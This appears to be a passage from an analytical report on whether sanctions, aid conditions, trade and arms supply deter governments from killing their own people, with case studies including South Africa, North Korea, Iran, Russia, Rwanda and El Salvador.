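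The government needed its black workforce at least as much. Black people made up about three-quarters of the population and did most of the manual work in mines, factories, farms and white homes. Apartheid was partly a way of keeping their labour while denying them power. After a wave of strikes in 1973, the government legally recognised black trade unions in 1979, years before the heaviest sanctions. In 1987 some 300,000 black miners struck for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and largely won, but they still could not run the mines without black labour.

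The foreign and domestic pressures were hard to separate. Campaigners abroad had been urging banks to leave for years, but the banks left when the revolt made their loans look unsafe. Wood lists the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, among the opposition groups that gained support and legitimacy from sanctions. Some leading businessmen, who had to think about both their creditors and their workers, flew to Zambia in 1985 to meet the ANC's exiled leaders against the government's wishes.

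The government first responded with harsher repression, declaring a nationwide state of emergency in 1986 and detaining tens of thousands of people. Wood allows for this sequence, in which repression rises under sanctions and falls only if they succeed. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. Thousands of people then died in political violence before South Africans of all races voted in a general election in 1994.

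Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to sanctions. South Africa's economy had been weak since the 1970s, and the price of gold fell after 1980. The collapse of Soviet power in eastern Europe made the ANC look less dangerous to whites. De Klerk also answered to several million white voters, who felt the country's isolation in their incomes, travel and sport. More than two-thirds of them backed his negotiations in a 1992 referendum. A dictator who has to satisfy only a few thousand officers and officials can shelter them from most of the effects of isolation.

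The South African case is a poor guide to how sanctions would affect a ruler who does not depend on his subjects. If machines had worked the mines, the strikes would have done the government almost no harm. A revolt that could not interrupt production might not have frightened bankers, and business would have had less reason to seek a settlement. The government would still have needed foreign oil and credit, but sanctions would have had to achieve the same result without the added pressure from a workforce it could not replace.

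### When sanctions have changed how rulers treat their subjects

Sanctions seem to have the best chance when the people they hurt can also punish the ruler. White South Africans, for example, could vote their government out. Wood's results also support this, since UN sanctions on democracies were associated with less repression, though this finding can rest on only a handful of cases. American sanctions on democracies showed no such benefit.

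Sanctions also work better when the ruler can give way without losing power. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, the United States cut off credit and blocked its application to join the International Monetary Fund. Poland was deep in debt to Western lenders. The government released most of its political prisoners in 1984, and Washington responded by dropping its objection to membership. It released nearly all the rest in 1986, and in response Washington lifted the remaining sanctions a few months later. The government could free prisoners and still stay in power. It also had domestic reasons to be lenient, including its need for cooperation from the millions of workers who had joined the Solidarity trade union.

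Sanctions may give a ruler who has already committed mass killing no reason to stop, because foreign governments may be unwilling to lift them while he remains in office. Sanctions also have less effect when other buyers and lenders replace those who withdraw. Wood notes that when the United States restricted trade with Iran in the 1980s, European firms took over much of the oil business that American companies had left.

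## How North Korea, Iran and Russia withstand sanctions

North Korea, Iran and Russia have faced some of the heaviest sanctions of this century, and all three regimes are still in power. Few of these sanctions were imposed for state killing. The UN sanctioned North Korea and Iran mainly for their nuclear programmes, and Western governments sanctioned Russia mainly for invading Ukraine. These cases are therefore poor evidence of whether sanctions deter killing, but any penalty for killing would have to overcome the same defences.

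### How a government absorbs the loss

One defence is domestic substitution, or making at home what the country used to import. It takes years, and the goods are usually worse and more expensive. After foreign carmakers and suppliers left Russia in 2022, its car production fell by about two-thirds in a year, and the maker of Lada sold some models without airbags.

A government still needs foreign currency to buy what it cannot make, so it looks for exports that outsiders cannot easily block. A pipeline to a friendly neighbour is safe from a hostile navy. Weapons and soldiers can travel by rail, and a thief can move stolen cryptocurrency without a ship or a bank. But a government with only one or two customers has to take the price they offer.

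Oil that must go by sea can travel in a shadow fleet of mostly old tankers whose owners hide their identity. The crews switch off tracking transponders, fly false flags and pump oil from ship to ship to disguise its origin. Buyers expect a discount for the risk. In late 2025 Iranian crude sold in China for roughly $8 to $10 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. A $9 discount on 1.4 million barrels a day costs Iran about $4.6 billion a year, before it pays the middlemen.

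Payments are harder to disguise than oil, because most banks that handle international transfers need access to dollars. Russia and Iran have built substitutes for SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, and they settle much of their trade in roubles or yuan, or by barter. How well these arrangements work depends on how many foreign banks are willing to join them. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that financed Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. Trade continued through smaller banks and agents, who charged for the service.

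A single great power can help a sanctioned government by buying its exports, selling it parts and vetoing measures against it in the UN Security Council. The sanctioned government then has less bargaining power with that great power because it depends on its help.

The government can pass any remaining loss on to its subjects through inflation, taxes or shortages, though people may riot, and engineers and doctors may leave.

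### North Korea

North Korea is the closest of the three to autarky, an economy without foreign trade. It publishes no official statistics, so most estimates of its economy come from South Korea's central bank, which relies on intelligence and trade data (Hürriyet Daily News, *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*).

In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders against Covid-19, and recorded trade with China fell by about 80 percent that year. Estimates by South Korea's central bank, given in NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026), show the economy shrinking by 4.5 percent in 2020 and continuing to shrink for two more years. The total fall was only about 5 percent, and the government never looked close to losing control. It still had some foreign inputs, including crude oil that came from China by pipeline. The ruling family had also stayed in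 power through a far worse crisis. After Soviet support ended in 1991, a famine killed between several hundred thousand and more than two million people.

UN sanctions in 2017 banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. China enforced the bans at first, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018. But North Korea's output is now above its 2017 level, according to estimates by South Korea's central bank reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The economy grew by 3.1 percent in 2023, 3.7 percent in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025.

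The bank credits economic cooperation with Russia, more trade with China and state projects at home. North Korea sent Russia about 15,000 combat troops after the two countries signed a treaty in June 2024, and its factories make weapons for the Russian army. In exchange it gets money, food and energy. Trains between Beijing and Pyongyang resumed in March 2026 after six years.

Hackers working for the North Korean government stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, most of it in a single raid on the exchange Bybit, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. That equals 6 percent of North Korea's national income, which South Korea's central bank estimates at $33.8 billion, and about three-quarters of the North's recorded foreign trade in 2024. Brokers who convert the cryptocurrency into cash keep part of it.

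Mines and textile factories need many workers, while hacking needs a few thousand specialists. By blocking coal and textile exports, sanctions may have pushed North Korea's government towards income that depends even less on its subjects.

North Korea remains poor despite these methods, with income per head at about 3.6 percent of South Korea's. Few rulers elsewhere could keep power in a country that poor, so not every government under sanctions could use the same methods.

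### Iran

Iran relied far more on seaborne trade. Before the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, China bought about 90 percent of the oil Iran exported, mostly through small independent refineries that did little business in dollars. American sanctions made these sales less profitable but never stopped them.

In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, including an arms embargo and asset freezes. The rial fell to a record low. But Russia and China declared the step invalid, and American sanctions already covered the oil trade, so exports changed little.

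A naval blockade halted Iran's crude exports, which sanctions had not done. The United States announced the blockade in April 2026, suspended it in June during talks and restored it in mid-July. MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026) reports that, by 1 September, ship trackers had seen no new Iranian crude pass through the Strait of Hormuz to China for about seven weeks. Some crude had got out every month even under the toughest sanctions of 2019 and 2020. Iran's loadings fell from about 2 million barrels a day in March to at most 255,000 in August.

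The episode also showed how little China needed Iran. Iran raised its exports during the summer truce, but many cargoes waited at sea because Chinese refiners had found cheaper crude in Iraq, the UAE and Qatar, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). Liu and Chen's *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (2026) describes how prices for Iranian oil jumped once the blockade returned, but by then Iran had less to sell.

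Iran still gets some goods past the blockade. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea* cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Iran exported about $1 billion of bottled gas, refined products, bitumen and petrochemicals during the blockade, in more than 180 cargoes. Many went to the UAE while its government was cracking down on Iran's evasion networks. Iran also sends oil overland to Iraq and across the Caspian Sea to Russia. The US military says it has blocked more than $33 billion of oil. If both figures are roughly right, the smuggled cargoes made up for about 3 percent of the lost sales.

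Iran's output between late March and late June was 10.1 percent lower than a year earlier, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran economy contracts during US war* (2026). IranOilGas Network's *IMF projects 7.6% contraction in Iran's economy in 2026* reports that the International Monetary Fund projects a fall of 7.6 percent for the whole year. War damage accounts for part of the decline.

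Ordinary Iranians bear much of the loss through higher prices. *Iran's Food Inflation Exceeds 114% as Industrial Action Persists* (Galestan, 2026) cites the Statistical Center of Iran's figure of 91 percent annual inflation in the month to 21 November. If food costs 114 percent more than a year ago, a worker whose pay has not risen can buy less than half as much of it. Inflation can even help the government for a while. If it prints money to pay soldiers and officials, they can spend it before prices catch up, while people with fixed wages or savings lose purchasing power. An analyst quoted by MarineLink warned that the loss of oil income could force Iran to print money in this way.

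The US Treasury says its campaign against Iran's economy is working. It has sanctioned some 1,700 targets since February 2025, and the rial has reached another record low (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). These figures measure economic damage, but the stated aim is to make Iran accept that it will never have a nuclear weapon. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, expects Iran's economy to shrink by 9 percent this year but doubts that this will win strategic concessions (Fitzgerald 2026, *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions*).

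A blockade and a war have reduced Iran's output by about a tenth, far less than the 48 percent in the worked example of rulers who live on rents, although the government's own income has surely fallen by a larger share. Few countries could be blockaded this way. The target has to export by sea and be too weak to drive off the navy, and the blockading country has to accept the risks of an act of war.

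### Russia

The loss of Gulf oil has helped Russia by raising prices. Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета выросли в ноябре на 45% год к году* (2026) puts the price Russia uses to calculate its oil taxes at $101.5 a barrel in October 2026, up from $53.7 a year earlier. In November the state collected 768.6 billion roubles ($9.4 billion) from oil and gas, nearly 45 percent more than in November 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). When sanctions take one large exporter off the market, the higher prices can therefore fund another exporter's war.

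Russia's oil and gas revenue was unusually high in November, but over the first eleven months of 2026 it was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, as Haberler's *Rusya'nın petrol ve doğal gaz geliri kasımda yüzde 45 artışla 769 milyar* (2026) reports. Oil and gas now supply only about a fifth of the state's income. Between January and September, energy receipts fell by 17.2 percent while other receipts rose by 18.8 percent, according to finance ministry data in EconoTimes' *Russia’s Oil and Gas Revenue Fell 17.2% in January-September* (2026).

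Part of that increase came from ordinary Russians, since the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in January. It also pays volunteers signing bonuses often worth more than a year's average wages, because it needs soldiers and fears the reaction to another large call-up. So Russia has coped with lost rents partly by depending more on its subjects.

Russia entered the war with about $640 billion in reserves, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of it within days. The central bank restricted transfers abroad, and the government made exporters sell most of their foreign currency. High energy prices helped more than these controls did. In 2022 Russia earned over $200 billion more from abroad than it paid out, which made up for much of the frozen reserves. But it has drawn heavily on its savings at home. The liquid part of the National Wealth Fund, which stores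 past oil revenue, fell by about two-thirds between early 2022 and the start of 2025.

Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1 percent in 2022 and then grew by more than 4 percent in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. Growth slowed to about 1 percent in 2025.

Russia's import substitution has been least successful in electronics and machinery. Much of what Moscow calls import substitution has replaced Western suppliers with Chinese ones. American officials said in 2024 that China had supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023, and nearly 70 percent of its imported machine tools in the last quarter of that year. Chinese brands also took more than half of Russia's new car market. This dependence raised the prices Russia paid. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the price of export-controlled Chinese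 goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers and by 9 percent for others.

### How UN monitoring was dismantled

Enforcing sanctions requires finding out who breaks them. The UN has often given this job to panels of experts. These small groups examine cargoes, trace payments and publish names so that banks, insurers and governments know whom to refuse.

The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea began work in 2009. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed its renewal, although 13 of the 15 members of the Security Council voted in favour and China abstained. Russia's ambassador argued that the panel had come to serve Western interests, and wanted the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date. A more obvious motive was that Russia was now buying North Korean arms, despite having voted for the embargo on them. In the panel's last days, UN monitors reported that wreckage from a missile that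 struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January was North Korean.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN later that year. It publishes similar evidence, but Russia and China do not participate.

Russia and China could not stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025, because under the 2015 deal the sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Extending the monitoring panel's mandate did require a Council vote, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained, as Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026) reports.

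China's representative blamed the impasse on America's withdrawal from the nuclear deal and its two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The European Union's delegate insisted the panel was still needed. The two vetoes left the sanctions in place but made them easier to break quietly. A government that does not want to enforce them can now dismiss the remaining evidence of violations as the work of America and its allies.

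### What China does with its hold

None of the three countries is self-sufficient, though North Korea has shown that it can survive on very little trade for a few years.

| | Dependence on China | What happened when trade fell sharply |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 98% of recorded trade in 2024 | Output fell by about 5% between 2019 and 2022 |
| Iran | About 90% of oil exports before the war | Output fell by about 10% in spring 2026, partly through war damage |
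| Russia | About a third of goods trade, and most imported microelectronics | China has never imposed a comparable cut |

China therefore has more leverage over these governments than any Western country does. Analysts told CBS News that Iran would probably survive the latest American sanctions unless Washington also took serious action against China (*If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran*).

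China has put pressure on North Korea over its weapons programmes, but there is no public record of similar pressure over its prison camps. China reportedly cut off the country's oil for three days in 2003, shortly before talks on the nuclear programme, and it voted for the sanctions of 2017. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2014 that the North Korean state was committing crimes against humanity in the camps. China sends back many people who escape from North Korea. It also did not publicly threaten to cut its purchases of Iranian oil when Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026.

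Of the three countries, Russia comes closest to being an exception. In November 2022, Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had also warned Russia privately. If those warnings had any effect, they may have prevented killing on an enormous scale. But Chinese firms kept selling Russia parts for the drones and missiles that hit Ukrainian cities.

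China may have applied more pressure in private than the record shows. It pressed Sudan to admit UN peacekeepers to Darfur in 2007, when campaigners were linking the killing there to the Beijing Olympics. It has strong reasons to be cautious with North Korea, whose collapse could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to the Chinese border. North Korea would find a Chinese threat to cut off all trade hard to believe, and Russia's purchases from North Korea have weakened such a threat.

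Sanctions have also moved trade away from the governments most likely to object to killing. The European Union's share of Russia's foreign trade fell from more than a third in 2021 to about a tenth in 2024, so Europe has much less trade left to withdraw in response to anything Russia does next.

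## Aid conditions, trade and Western ties as levers over dependent autocracies

China has seldom used its hold over other governments to make them kill fewer people. Western governments have tried this more often, and their best chance came in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was gone, China was still poor, and an autocrat who needed loans, aid or markets had almost nowhere else to turn.

### Regimes with strong and weak ties to the West

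Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) traced what became of 35 governments from that period, all of which held competitive but unfair elections. Opposition parties could campaign and occasionally win, but incumbents usually had most of the money and the support of broadcasters and judges. In 1994 Mexico's ruling party admitted spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals combined.

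The book explains what happened to these governments partly by leverage and partly by linkage, the density of a country's economic, social, political and media ties to the West. Leverage increases the harm foreigners can do to a ruler if they decide to punish abuse, and linkage makes them more likely to decide to. If many citizens trade, study or have relatives abroad, news of a stolen election travels fast and foreign campaigners take it up. Linkage also gives exporters and officials with foreign contracts or careers a reason to desert the ruler, because they suffer if their country becomes an outcast. An earlier article by Levitsky and Way, *International Linkage and Democratization*, concluded that diplomatic pressure and aid conditions were rarely enough alone, and that linkage contributed more consistently.

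These were the outcomes between 1990 and 2008:

| Region | Regimes | Became democratic | Ruler fell, but no democracy | Ruler or chosen successor stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Americas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Former Soviet Union | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 35 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

In Eastern Europe and the Americas, where ties to the West were extensive, ten of twelve regimes became democratic. Elsewhere, five of 23 did. There, much depended on how well organised the ruling party and security forces were.

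Slovakia and Belarus were both small former communist countries whose leaders bullied the press and the opposition in the mid-1990s. In 1997 the European Union left Slovakia out of the first group of ex-communist countries it invited to membership talks, objecting specifically to how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar governed. Slovaks could see their neighbours moving towards membership without them. Turnout in the 1998 election reached 84 percent, and Mečiar lost power. Belarus had no prospect of membership. When President Alexander Lukashenko rewrote the constitution to give himself almost total power, the EU froze a partnership agreement, but Russia went on selling Belarus cheap oil and gas, and Lukashenko claimed a seventh term in 2025.

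Linkage is hard to separate from other advantages, such as being near rich democracies or having an offer of EU membership. Causation may also run the other way, because a government that is already opening up attracts more trade, students and charities. The best reply to these doubts is that Guyana, Macedonia and Romania became democratic despite unfavourable domestic conditions.

A country's transition to democracy also does not show that its ruler refrained from killing. Serbia counts as a success in the table because Milošević fell in 2000. By then, Bosnian Serb forces that his government had financed had killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, and his own forces had killed thousands of Albanians in Kosovo. Serbia's ties to the West may have helped end his rule, but they did not prevent these killings.

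*The Myth of Democratic Recession* (Levitsky and Way, 2015) disputed the widespread view that democracy was in global retreat. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) is gloomier about Western influence, concluding that leverage and linkage have lost much of their force. Chinese and Russian support has made autocrats less dependent on the West, and Western governments have lost interest in promoting democracy. By 2019, six countries with strong Western ties had competitive authoritarian governments, and Nicaragua and Venezuela had become full dictatorships.

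Nicaragua's government dismantled much of the country's democracy in the decade before 2018, when it killed hundreds of people while crushing protests. American aid and trade held steady during that decade, partly because the government cooperated with Washington on drugs and border security. Venezuela also gave it an estimated $4.5 billion. Nicaragua still had ties to the United States, but businessmen and officials had little reason to break with a ruler if they did not expect Washington to punish him.

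Even so, only five of the original 35 regimes were full autocracies in 2019. Levitsky and Way attribute much of this to the rulers' weakness. In Kyrgyzstan, which was not one of the 35, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president in 2010. That restraint comes from inside the country, and a ruler with more reliable forces would escape it.

### When a threat to cut aid is believable

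During the Cold War, donors often had strategic reasons to keep funding a government whatever it did. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that this made their threats to cut aid hard to believe. In Zimbabwe, for example, the army killed perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 people in Matabeleland between 1983 and 1987, most of them Ndebele civilians, and Britain continued its aid. The United States suspended aid in 1986, but only after a Zimbabwean minister had insulted it at an Independence Day party.

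After the Soviet Union collapsed, donors had less to lose by withdrawing support, and recipients had fewer alternatives. Dunning re-examined data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy only after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) reports a similar shift in a wider sample covering 1973 to 2010. Aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, although strategically important governments could still use it to resist change afterwards.

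In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would tie future aid to democracy and human rights. The number of African countries that allowed only one party by law fell from 29 in 1989 to zero in 1994. But donors mostly asked for elections, and rulers learned to hold them without giving up much else. Some rulers became more violent. Donors withheld new aid from Kenya in November 1991, and President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties within weeks. Over the next two years, politicians in his party stirred up attacks on ethnic groups likely to vote against him, and about 1,500 people died.

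Simple comparisons of aid and repression run into a selection problem, because donors may favour governments that already behave better. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, avoid this problem by using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet. The presidency passes between member states every six months in an order fixed in advance. The country that holds it from July to December, when the Council settles the budget, can steer money towards its former colonies. Whether Britain or France holds the presidency then has nothing to do with how an African government treats its people, so the resulting change in aid is close to random.

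Carnegie and Marinov's study covers the twenty annual budgets from 1986 to 2005. *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (Iannantuoni 2021) uses the same data and finds that a former colony received about 13 to 16 percent more EU aid after its former colonizer had held the EU presidency in the second half of the year. Presidencies in the first half, which could not influence the budget, brought no increase. Carnegie and Marinov found that the extra aid improved human rights, measured as a four-year average. The gains did not last once the aid fell back, according to the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that the economist Chris Blattman posted online.

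The human rights index in that study adds up seven freedoms: speech, religion, assembly, voting, workers' rights, and movement within the country and abroad. It does not count killings. Iannantuoni's preliminary results confirm the improvement on this index but show no significant change in democracy or in Fariss's scores, which do cover killing and torture. The rise in aid was also uneven. Former French colonies benefited from French presidencies, while former British colonies received less than other countries after two of the three British presidencies. The experiment also does not show that conditions produced the gains, since the extra money might have helped by paying for courts or election officials. It measures the effect of a modest amount of extra aid, which is quite different from the effect of threatening to cut off aid to a ruler who kills.

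### Rwanda and its donors

Between 1991 and 1993, foreign aid to Rwanda was a little under a fifth of national income, so its donors had about as much leverage as donors ever get. They pressed President Habyarimana to legalise other parties, which he did in 1991. They also pressed him to negotiate with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army that had invaded in 1990. In August 1993 he signed the Arusha Accords, which promised the rebels five cabinet posts, two-fifths of the soldiers in a merged army and half the officers.

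Meanwhile, Habyarimana's supporters were training militias and importing machetes. In March 1993 an international commission of human rights groups had reported that officials were organising massacres of Tutsi, which had killed about 2,000 people since 1990. Belgium briefly recalled its ambassador, but the main donors went on paying. In early 1994 they threatened to withhold money because Habyarimana was slow to install the new government. On 6 April unknown attackers shot down his plane. Extremists took control, and over the next hundred days they and their followers killed at least 500,000 people.

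In the earlier worked example, a demand to share output raised the penalty needed to deter killing. Rwanda's donors made a similar demand by penalizing the government for refusing to share power, but they did not add the penalty needed to deter it from massacring Tutsi.

Donors were not the only source of pressure on Habyarimana. The rebels came close to the capital in February 1993, and he might have had to share power or lose the war whatever the donors said. The extremists who took over in April 1994 had opposed the accords all along, so threats to the budget had little influence on them. Alison Des Forges, who wrote Human Rights Watch's 1999 history of the genocide, argued that foreign governments could still have taken the easy step of announcing that they would never aid a government that came to power through genocide. Because the country was so poor, that might have made some officials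 hesitate to take part.

### What trade can and cannot do

People who say that trade restrains killing may mean that governments of open economies kill less, that trade agreements can enforce human rights, or that abusive governments lose customers.

The political scientist Barbara Harff found evidence in 2003 that mass killing is less likely in countries open to trade. She compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or politicide. The risk was about two and a half times as high in countries where trade was small relative to the economy. Harff measured trade the year before the killing began, so the killing cannot have reduced it. But a regime that distrusts foreigners and despises a minority may both restrict trade and kill, without one causing the other. Harff interpreted openness mainly as a sign that a country's elite was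 willing to follow rules.

Openness also lumps together very different kinds of trade. Exporting shirts makes a ruler depend on workers, while exporting oil does not.

Fear of losing trade can restrain a ruler only if killing puts trade at risk, and there is little sign that it does. Across 175 countries between 1970 and 2017, genocide did not significantly reduce a country's total trade, after accounting for its income, trade barriers and civil war, though civil war usually did. Only nine genocides have good enough records to compare trade before and after, and trade fell significantly in only one, Rwanda's, by about a third. Myanmar's trade more than doubled between 2010 and 2018, although its army drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in 2017 and killed thousands. These figures do not count any governments that refrained from killing because they feared losing trade.

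Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2005 study of 177 states from 1972 to 2002 found that governments tended to become less repressive after joining trade agreements that made market access depend on respect for human rights. Agreements that only mentioned rights made no consistent difference, and neither did human rights treaties. But governments may sign enforceable clauses because they already intend to respect rights. In 2013 Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt compared governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

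Western governments have rarely enforced aid and trade conditions, and the results in the worst cases have been poor. In January 2022 the United States ended Ethiopia's duty-free access to its market because of atrocities in the Tigray war. Thousands of garment workers lost their jobs, but the war continued until November, when the government had the upper hand. In 2020 the EU withdrew similar privileges from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, worth some €1 billion a year, after Prime Minister Hun Sen banned the main opposition party. Hun Sen, whose chief backer by then was China, kept the ban in place.

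Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, studied trade between pairs of countries from 1990 to 2008. They found that abuse reduced a country's exports only when human rights organisations publicised it, and then only to countries that respected rights themselves. This may be partly because campaigners concentrate on governments that have already fallen out with the West and are losing trade for that reason. Even if the effect is real, it gives an abusive government a reason to sell to other abusive governments, which do not seem to buy less when abuse is publicised.

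### Control of payment networks

Losing access to a network that everyone uses is harder to get round than losing one buyer among several, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Banks prefer to deal through the institutions that most other banks use, so payments concentrate in a few hubs. Most international dollar payments, for instance, pass through banks in the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor the payments, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut somebody out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Few governments have both the hubs and the agencies to exploit them.

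Financial sanctions have partly constrained Myanmar's generals, who seized power in 2021 and have killed thousands of civilians since. In June 2023 the United States sanctioned two state banks that they used for foreign currency. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported that the generals' purchases of military supplies through foreign banks fell by about a third over the following financial year. Sales by firms in Singapore, whose government had begun its own investigation, fell by about nine-tenths. But sales by firms in Thailand roughly doubled, and the army went on bombing villages.

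Cutting off a trading partner also hurts the country that does it, especially if its economy is small. Trade of $10 billion a year equals a fifth of a $50 billion economy but a thousandth of a $10 trillion one. Western governments can therefore afford to punish Cambodia or Myanmar, and often don't for reasons that have little to do with cost. Punishing a large supplier is harder. The EU got about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine, it banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas, and Russia itself shut off most of the pipelines. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Within weeks of its widest restrictions, the United States had agreed to a truce that lowered some tariffs and suspended some export controls.

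### Other lenders and the American withdrawal

Money from other donors can quickly cancel the effect of a Western threat to cut aid, as it did in Egypt. In July 2013 the Egyptian army overthrew an elected president, and within days Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had promised $12 billion. American aid, most of it military, was about $1.5 billion a year. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 protesters killed by the security forces in a Cairo square on 14 August. When Western governments talked of cutting aid, Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said Arab countries would make up the difference. The United States held back some weapons and cash that autumn and had released them by 2015.

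Egypt has since become even harder to threaten. In 2024 the Emirates agreed to a $35 billion investment deal. The EU promised €7.4 billion, largely because it wanted Egypt's help in stopping migrants, and donors who need a government's help are in a weak position to criticize it.

China gives autocrats another alternative to Western support, though not a dependable one. Its lending to African governments fell from a peak of about $28 billion in 2016 to about $1 billion by 2022. Chinese aid can weaken Western conditions even for governments that keep borrowing from the West. The economist Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to loans to African countries that received more Chinese aid.

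The United States has given up much of its leverage. In January 2025 it froze most foreign aid. By March it had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and in July it closed the agency. The cuts applied whether or not the recipient governments were abusive. A government that lost its aid through no fault of its own has no more aid to lose by killing people, and little reason to believe that good behaviour would bring the money back. Where aid had paid for election observers, independent newspapers or human rights lawyers, the cuts also removed some of the people who would have reported abuses.

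It is too early to say whether governments have become more repressive as a result. Richard Nielsen and colleagues found in 2011 that earlier sudden, severe drops in aid had made armed conflict more likely to break out, apparently because governments could no longer afford to buy off or deter their opponents. Most mass atrocities take place during civil wars, so cuts on this scale, even if not intended as punishment, may raise the risk of killing.

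## Arms suppliers and military patrons

Governments that need no foreign aid often still need foreign weapons. Few countries can build fighter aircraft, and most of those that do import engines or electronics. A ruler can pass a loss of income on to the public but not a shortage of military helicopters, so an arms supplier should have more influence over an army at war than a donor or trading partner has.

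Killing civilians seldom requires helicopters. Philip Verwimp found that about half the victims of the 1994 genocide in Kibuye, a province of western Rwanda, were killed with machetes and only about 15 percent with firearms. Aircraft and artillery matter more when the intended victims live behind a front line. Stopping the supply of heavy weapons therefore mainly protects people whom soldiers can't reach on foot, and does little for those in towns the army already holds.

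### How fast a shortage bites

These are rough orders of magnitude, and they vary with an army's stocks and how hard it is fighting:

| What the army gets from abroad | When it feels the loss |
|---|---|
| Shared intelligence and cloud services | Hours or days |
| Shells, bombs and missiles | Weeks or months |
| Jet fuel | Weeks or months |
| Parts and technicians for aircraft and armour | Months or years |
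| Training | Years |
| Rifles and their ammunition | Often never, because rifles last for decades and many countries make the ammunition |

Cutting off digital services works quickly but can still fail. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Spare parts are harder to replace, but an army runs out of them slowly. The United States restricted military supplies to Indonesia in 1999, and when a tsunami struck Sumatra five years later, most of Indonesia's Hercules transport planes could not fly, partly for lack of American parts. A massacre can be over in a week, so a supplier who wants to stop one has to rely on the army's fear of future shortages.

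### El Salvador, 1983

In 1983 El Salvador's army was losing ground to Marxist guerrillas and needed American aid to keep fighting. Death squads closely linked to the army and police were murdering trade unionists, teachers and opposition politicians. In November the US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, warned that aid depended on action against the squads, as Time's *Death threats, army setbacks* reported. Vice President George Bush visited on 9 December, publicly condemned them and gave the government a list of suspects, according to the Truth Commission that the United Nations set up after the war.

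The CIA's declassified assessment *El Salvador* (1985) reports that the high command was ready to meet some American demands, such as sending notorious officers abroad, because it badly needed the aid. The Treasury Police, the most feared of the security forces, transferred or discharged about 110 men from its intelligence section.

The human rights office of the Catholic archdiocese, Tutela Legal, recorded a steep fall in killings. Its figures appear in Americas Watch's *Preliminary Report on the Human Rights Situation* (1985):

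| | Death-squad killings | Disappearances |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1983 | 810 | 326 |
| July–December 1983 | 449 | 209 |
| January–June 1984 | 185 | 139 |
| July–December 1984 | 40 | 57 |

Death-squad killings began to fall before Bush arrived. If they had kept falling at the rate of late 1983, there would have been about 390 in 1984. There were 225, so by this estimate the visit saved about 160 people. If killings would otherwise have stayed at their late-1983 level, the visit saved about 670. The higher estimate may be closer to the truth, because the State Department thought the squads had become very active again in October and November 1983.

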